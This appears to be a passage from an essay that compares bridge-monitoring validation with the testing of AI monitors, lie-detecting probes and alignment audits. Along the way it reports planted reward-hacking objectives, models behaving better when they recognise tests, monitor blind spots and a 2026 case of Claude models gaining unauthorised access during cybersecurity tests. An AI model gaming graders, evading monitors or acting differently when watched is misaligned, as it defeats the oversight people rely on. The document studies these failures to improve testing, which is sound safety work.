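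Farrar (2025) is more hopeful, and in *The Past, Present and Future of Structural Health Monitoring* considers the technology arguably on the verge of widespread industrial use. That is easy to believe for pipes and industrial plants, where one system for measuring wall thickness already had more than 14,000 sensors at about 150 sites by 2018. Each sensor measures the steel directly beneath it, and a temperature reading corrects most of the error. Inferring damage to a bridge from the vibration of the whole structure is much harder, and nobody has yet published a detection curve for such a monitor across a full year of weather.

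## Which validation practices transfer to safety-critical AI?

The validation practices that bridge engineers recommend could apply to two kinds of AI. One is a learned component with a single job, such as the part of a car's software that finds pedestrians in camera images, or a program that marks suspicious spots on X-rays. People can usually check its answers. The other is a monitor that watches a general-purpose model, such as a chatbot or a coding agent, and flags attacks by users and the model's own lies or attempts to get around human control. Nobody can list every situation such a model will meet, and its worst behaviour may never have happened before. The monitor's designers, like bridge owners, therefore have few or no examples of the failures they need to detect.

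In the table's last column, "measured" means researchers have tested the point on AI systems, and "analogy" means the argument for it relies on a similarity to bridges.

| Practice | Learned component | Monitor of a general-purpose model | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out whole units | Transfers directly | Transfers directly | Measured for both |
| Check what else the score predicts | Directly | Directly | Measured for both |
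| Cover all conditions in the baseline | Directly, as operating limits | With changes | Rules for components, analogy for monitors |
| Known damage in steps | With changes | With changes, as deliberately flawed models | A few experiments |
| 29 detections out of 29 | Only with independent trials | Not with flawed models from one base | Arithmetic |
| Alarm limits fixed in advance, outside testers | Directly | Directly | Engineering practice for components, analogy for monitors |
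| Retest after every change | Directly | With changes | Rules for components, analogy for monitors |

### Holding out hospitals and data sets

In medical imaging, the equivalent of splitting by bearing is splitting by hospital. In 2018, John Zech and colleagues trained a neural network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Its AUC was 0.931 on other X-rays from those two systems and 0.815 on X-rays from a third. A network could identify which of the two systems an X-ray came from more than 99.9% of the time. Knowing the system would help predict pneumonia, because about a third of the X-rays from one system showed it, compared with about 1% from the other.

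In 2021, the medical device regulators of the United States, Canada and Britain published ten nonbinding principles for machine learning. One principle is that developers should keep test data independent of training data, taking into account patients, sites and how clinics acquired the data.

Tests of a monitor for language models should hold out a whole data set of prompts or a whole type of attack. Many of these monitors are probes, which are small classifiers, often just weighted sums, that take the model's activations as input. Activations are the numbers a model calculates as it processes text, so a probe needs very little extra computation.

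Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, trained probes to recognise malicious prompts, such as requests for help with crimes or instructions hidden in an e-mail that an AI agent reads. The 105,000 prompts came from 18 data sets. On Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, the probe's AUC was 0.996 with an ordinary random split. When Fomin instead trained the probe on 17 data sets, tested it on the one left out, and repeated this for each data set, the AUC fell to 0.912. Across four models, the drop ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

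A monitor has to run at a low false-alarm rate, where one with an AUC of 0.912 may miss most malicious prompts. If the scores of malicious and harmless prompts followed bell curves of equal width, a fall in AUC from 0.996 to 0.912 would cut the detection rate at 1% false alarms from 92% to 34%. Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, but 34% is not far from the 43% that another group measured for probes on shifted data.

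As with the bearings, the probes probably learned to recognise the data set. Eleven of the data sets contained only attacks or only harmless prompts, so recognising the data set was enough to get the label right, and a classifier that Fomin trained to identify a prompt's source was correct 96.6% of the time. This evidence is circumstantial, and the drop was also large, 12.5 points on average, in data sets that mixed both kinds of prompt. David and Fomin (2026) add in *Prompted to Discriminate* that the shortcuts Fomin identified do not causally account for the gap. Part of the drop may occur because some attacks are unlike those in the training data. The AUC calculation also ranks scores from many separately trained probes together, which could lower the result a little if their scales differ.

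Fomin tried several standard remedies, including training the probe to ignore the source of a prompt, but none closed the gap. David and Fomin had more success when they added a short instruction after the user's message, asking the model to classify it, and applied the probe there. With whole data sets held out, this raised the AUC by up to about 4 points and helped in 22 of 27 combinations of model and data set. The labels "A" and "B" worked as well as "malicious" and "benign", so the gain seems to come from making the model classify, not from the meaning of the labels. An instruction only to read the message carefully made no difference on average for Llama, but it raised the AUC on some data sets and cut it from 0.83 to 0.63 on another.

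According to *The Geometry of Lies* (2026), a lie-detecting probe that is nearly perfect on data like its training data can do worse than guessing on other data. Developers usually train these probes on statements a model made after being told to be honest or to deceive. Liars' Bench, a 2025 benchmark, contains 72,863 lies and honest answers from four models. On its questions about hazardous knowledge, only a probe trained on the benchmark itself detected the lies.

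Training on more kinds of data helps, as training on more bearings did. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that probes trained on one of five kinds of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly when the model lied to please the user or when the true answer differed from the one the user expected. A probe trained on every kind did well on all of them. That does not show how it would do on a lie unlike any in its training data, which is what a monitor is meant to catch.

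Engineers rarely hold out whole model families when they test a probe, because one model's activations do not correspond to another's, so each model needs its own probe. They can still check whether a method works across families. David and Fomin's added instruction gave a clear gain on Llama and Google's Gemma but little on Alibaba's Qwen, where the probe's performance was already close to its maximum.

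### Making the combinations that nature leaves out

Filling in combinations of conditions that are missing from a dataset is easier for language models than for bridges. A bridge engineer with no records of a cracked bridge in winter or a healthy one in summer may have to wait months for them, while researchers can write the missing examples for a language model in an afternoon.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, did so for eight published probes. They told three language models to play 15 characters with false beliefs, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician, and asked each character about 100 questions on which it would be wrong. The same models answered the same questions truthfully as ordinary assistants. After checking by hand, the team had 8,916 answers.

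In these data, the instruction to play a character appears with every false answer and no true one, so it predicts the label perfectly, as the season did on the invented bridge. The team therefore tested the eight probes on true and false answers that followed the same character instruction, and many failed.

To find out what the probes were responding to, the team built three more test sets in which truth conflicted with another property. One tests obedience by asking the model "What is 7+6?" and instructing it to answer in square brackets. The correct answer, "(13)", breaks the instruction, and the wrong answer, "[11]", follows it. A probe that has learned to detect obedience will therefore rate 11 as true. The other two sets separate truth from how probable an answer is and from what the character privately believes. Each of the eight probes failed at least one of the three tests.

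The team's own probe was trained on simple facts and on correct and incorrect answers that went against instructions. It passed all three tests, but the team also designed those tests, so another group might find a fourth confound that the probe fails on. Some of the failures also depend on how the team defines a lie. The team counts an answer as a lie if it contradicts the model's answers as an ordinary assistant, even if the user asked the model to play a flat-earther. Someone who wants to detect intentional deception could accept a probe that follows the character's beliefs.

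### Operating limits in place of seasons

A bridge baseline should cover a full year, whereas engineers of vehicles and aircraft specify the conditions in which a system is supposed to work, called its operational design domain. The United Nations regulation on automated lane keeping, for example, permits these systems only on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. Its first version set a top speed of 60 km/h, which member countries later raised to 130 km/h. In its guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency likewise asks applicants to define the operating conditions and show that their data cover them.

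Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, use a traffic-sign detector to explain why checking inputs against a system's written limits is not enough. For a detector developed for Europe, a Chinese sign is outside the limits, while a rare European sign is inside them but may have too few examples in the training images. Frost was a similar problem for the bridge model that had learned only from warm days. A check on the inputs therefore has to compare them with the training data too.

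Hodge and colleagues point out that the operating domain of a fully self-driving car is the whole world. The same is nearly true of a general-purpose language model, so its developer cannot collect a baseline that covers everything. The developer could still state limits for the monitor. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes built for Google's Gemini models struggle with very long inputs and with conversations of many turns. Because length is easy to measure, a monitor could have a validated range of conversation lengths, much as a bridge model has a validated range of temperatures, and its operator could treat anything longer as unmonitored. This is an argument by analogy, and no experiment yet shows how much such a limit would help.

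The analogy with weather is also limited because attackers look for whatever the monitor has not trained on, while frost does not depend on the model's training data. Fomin cites a 2025 study in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting to each one. A low miss rate on held-out data sets is therefore evidence that a monitor will catch new accidents and existing attacks, but much weaker evidence that it will catch someone trying to evade it.

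### Planting flaws on purpose

For learned components, the equivalent of known damage is a known difficulty, such as blurred images or a failing sensor, that engineers can introduce gradually. For general-purpose models, the equivalent is a model that researchers have trained to misbehave in a known way, so that others can try to find the flaw.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published an audit of this kind in March 2025. Researchers trained a model with a hidden objective, which was to exploit errors in the automated graders that reward models during training. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing the objective. Three teams found it. The fourth, which could converse with the model but had no access to its internals or training data, did not.

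This was a proper blind trial, which no bridge benchmark has yet had. But it tested only one flaw, so the fact that three of four teams found it doesn't give a detection rate for flaws in general. The trial does suggest, though on thin evidence, that access to the training data and the model's internals matters a good deal.

Researchers use smaller planted flaws to test lie detectors. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) describes models that researchers fine-tuned to know the user's gender but told to keep it secret. If such a model denies knowing, the researchers know it is lying, just as the Interstate 40 team knew which girder they had cut.

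Testing in graded steps, as on bridges, requires a measure of size. For a model that misbehaves at random, the size can be the share a of its conversations in which it does so. An auditor who reads n conversations and always recognises the misbehaviour has a chance of detecting it of

POD(a) = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

A test of 300 conversations has a 95% chance of revealing a flaw at least once if the flaw appears in 1% of conversations, and a 26% chance if it appears in 0.1%. This calculation doesn't help if the flaw appears only after a certain phrase, because detection then depends on whether anybody thinks to test that phrase. Similarly, a crack in a bridge is hard to detect from a vibration mode that hardly bends the bridge at that point, but an engineer can calculate where those points are.

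Subtle flaws also seem hard to make. Anthropic's February 2026 *Risk Report* cites the difficulty of producing subtly misaligned research models as part of its case that the company's ordinary models are unlikely to have dangerous aims. ("Misaligned" means having aims that the developer did not intend.) This difficulty is mildly reassuring about accidents but less so about the tests, because trials with too few small flaws provide little evidence of where detection begins to fail.

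A planted flaw may also be easier to find than a natural one, since a torch cut differs from decades of corrosion. Nobody knows how large this difference is for AI models. In one discouraging case from the field, the nonprofit METR, which evaluates AI models for dangerous capabilities, found some mild misbehaviour in Claude Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's own assessment had missed (*Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report*, 2026). METR concluded that similar behaviour might remain undetected.

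### Known incidents in real records

Adding simulated cracks to real bridge readings has a close equivalent in the monitoring of AI systems. An operator can insert records of known misbehaviour among the ordinary ones and count how many the monitor flags. Incidents in 2026 suggest this would be worthwhile.

In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. It had looked for such cases with an automated search of about 141,000 transcripts. The search missed a set of transcripts that contained another incident. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). A simple filter selected 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar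 severity.

Finding all four incidents is a good sign but weak evidence, because a system that detects only 47% of incidents would find all four about one time in twenty (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). The four also came from tests built by the same outside partner, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the scan. Inserting a few dozen varied incidents, written by people who had not designed the scan, would give a much better estimate of what it misses.

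The same inserted records would also show when a monitor has stopped working. Anthropic's August report disclosed a previously unnoticed eleven-month gap in a classifier related to chemical and biological weapons, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A missing classifier raises no alarms, just like a disconnected sensor on a healthy bridge. Inserting one known test case a day would probably have exposed the gap within a day, though this too is an inference from engineering practice rather than a tested result.

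The arithmetic of false alarms transfers unchanged. At a false-alarm rate of 1%, a scan of 481 million transcripts would flag about 4.8 million harmless ones. Two-stage scans like Anthropic's exist for this reason, but adding a second stage also means missing more incidents. If each stage independently catches 80% of incidents, the two together catch 64%.

### Why 29 flawed models may count as one

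An inspector of aircraft parts who finds the flaw in 29 of 29 test parts can claim a detection rate of at least 90% with 95% confidence. An auditor who finds the flaw in 29 of 29 deliberately flawed AI models can make the same claim only if the trials are independent. Researchers usually make such models by further training one base model, because training each from scratch is very expensive. The models then share nearly all their internal structure, so a technique that works on one will tend to work on the rest.

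The correction for recordings from one bridge gives a rough idea of the loss. If the outcomes for any two of the models have a correlation of 0.3, then

n_eff = 29 / (1 + 28 × 0.3) ≈ 3

Three hits out of three support a detection rate of only 37%. In the extreme case, where the technique works on either all 29 models or none, the models count as a single trial and support a rate of only 5%. The true correlation between models is unknown, so these figures show that correlation weakens the evidence, but not by how much.

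Varying the base models, training methods and kinds of flaw makes the test models less correlated, but few auditors could obtain 29 unrelated base models of similar ability. However, an audit that misses a planted flaw in even one model is not sensitive enough for that flaw, however correlated the models are. Auditors can therefore use flawed models to show that an audit method is inadequate, or that one method beats another, long before they can use them to certify a detection rate.

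### A result that would count as failure

Hodge and colleagues describe an established routine for validating learned components. Engineers write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. They keep the test data away from the people who train the model, and independent testers check the model before deployment. If it fails, the developers go back to earlier stages. Hodge and colleagues cite the view that current standards do not adequately address autonomous systems, so the routine is better established than its use in machine learning.

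Developers of general-purpose models have adopted parts of this by publishing risk reports, some of which outsiders review. These reports often lack a criterion for failure. METR objected in its March 2026 review that Anthropic had never specified what frequency or kind of misbehaviour would be incompatible with its claim that Opus 4.6 had no dangerous aims. METR also found few falsifiable predictions about which long tasks the model could complete, and noted that the main evidence for a limit on the model's abilities was a small survey of Anthropic employees. METR still agreed that the risk was very low.

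In the August report, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". METR published its assessment in October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited abilities rather than because of safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

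A bridge owner who has never tested a monitor on known damage can't tell whether a year without alarms means the bridge is sound or the monitor misses damage. The same problem applies to an AI safety assessment that has never been tested on models with known flaws. Suppose, for illustration, that one model in ten is dangerously misaligned and that an assessment clears 95% of safe models. If it also clears 80% of dangerous models, a cleared model still has an 8.6% chance of being dangerous. If it clears only 10% of them, the chance falls to 1.2%. Both assessments would produce the same clean report, so an outsider can tell them apart only by testing them on models with known flaws.

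The outside reviewers' independence is also limited. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, described their review as relatively lightweight, and gave Anthropic the right to veto or redact it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Still, people would expect a safety inspector to work under different terms, and METR expects different terms in future.

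Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk of auditing because companies do not yet make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify or falsify. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training has taught models to game the published alignment tests. The equivalent problem in bridge monitoring is a damage detector that may have been tuned on its test set. Fixing the failure criterion in advance would answer her first worry and keeping some tests secret would partly answer her second, and neither requires new science.

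### When the model recognises the test

Unlike a bridge, a language model may detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and behave better than it otherwise would. For this reason, METR's main disagreement with Anthropic in March was about the sensitivity of the alignment assessment. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) lists among the limitations of its analysis that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

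Running more tests does not solve the problem of a model recognising when it is being tested. If a model passes 3,000 independent tests, the auditor can claim with 95% confidence that it misbehaves in fewer than 0.1% of similar situations. But if the model recognises 90% of the tests and behaves well in all of those, only the other 300 are evidence about its ordinary behaviour, and they support a limit of 1%. The auditor does not know what share of the tests the model recognises, so cannot calculate the true limit.

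Anthropic has generated new scenarios for each run so that a model cannot have seen them before. METR expects that models can still recognise them as artificial. Evidence from ordinary use avoids this problem, and METR wrote that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 without several weeks of public use that passed without major incidents. But those weeks may not have included a rare opportunity for serious harm.

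Auditors could also treat evaluation awareness as a kind of known damage by training a model to misbehave only when its input shows no sign of a test, then checking whether their methods still find the flaw. Probes might help because they do not depend on the model's written output, but their results on new kinds of data give little reason to rely on them yet.

The reverse happened in the 2026 cybersecurity incidents. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. It therefore did real harm while it had every reason to believe it was in a test. A model that can't reliably tell tests from reality is less likely to fool its evaluators, but it may do real damage by mistake.

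### Flaws that no equation describes

Engineers can calculate roughly how much a given cut should lower a bridge's natural frequencies, so nobody mistook the rise in frequencies at the Interstate 40 bridge for damage. No comparable theory predicts how an unwanted goal would change a language model's activations or answers. A flaw in a model can also appear only with a particular topic, language or customer.

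This limit is real, but physics also gives bridge engineers only limited help. The theory did not make mild damage visible on the Z24 or Interstate 40 bridges, and weather can imitate the pattern it predicts. AI researchers can also run experiments that bridge engineers cannot. They can copy a model, add a flaw to one copy, give both copies the same million inputs and record every internal number. They can then undo the flaw and start again, whereas nobody can undo a cut tendon. Because all other conditions are the same, comparing the copies isolates the effect of the flaw, which the bridge experiments mostly could not do for damage.

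The test answers the question only for the flaw that researchers chose and the base model they used. Truth probes work on several kinds of statement, which hints that some properties have a shared form inside a model. Such a form could one day play part of the role that stiffness has in bridge theory. But the same probes fail on lies meant to please the user, so nobody has yet found such a form for lying in general.

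### Baselines that expire within months

A road bridge changes little in ten years apart from its surface, traffic and slow decay, whereas AI developers replace their models far sooner. METR evaluated Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 and its successor, Mythos 5.1, twelve weeks later. In June, METR (2026) ran the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks, and it solved too many of them for METR to establish an upper limit on its abilities. For the successor, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and relied mainly on information from Anthropic. METR had already concluded in March that Opus 4.6 plausibly differed enough from Opus 4.5 that the older model's good behaviour gave no strong assurance about the newer one.

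Medical device makers face a milder form of the problem. Since the end of 2022, American law has let them submit, along with a device, a plan that lists the changes they expect to make, the tests each change must pass and the risks involved. If the regulator approves the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. This matches the bridge practice of scaling the retest to the change. Such a plan suits a component whose next version does the same job slightly better, but it is hard to see how anyone could write one for a model whose next version has new capabilities.

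Developers can quickly repeat much of the validation that expires when a model changes. A bridge baseline takes a year to record because it must cover every season, whereas a developer can run a year's worth of stored conversations through a new model in days. Developers can also automatically rerun tests that use held-out data, inserted incidents and checks for confounds on every version. Human audits, creating new flawed models and recording ordinary use take longer. Developers must also retrain the probe because a new model produces different activations, and the probe's new false-alarm rate is valid only for conversations like the stored ones.
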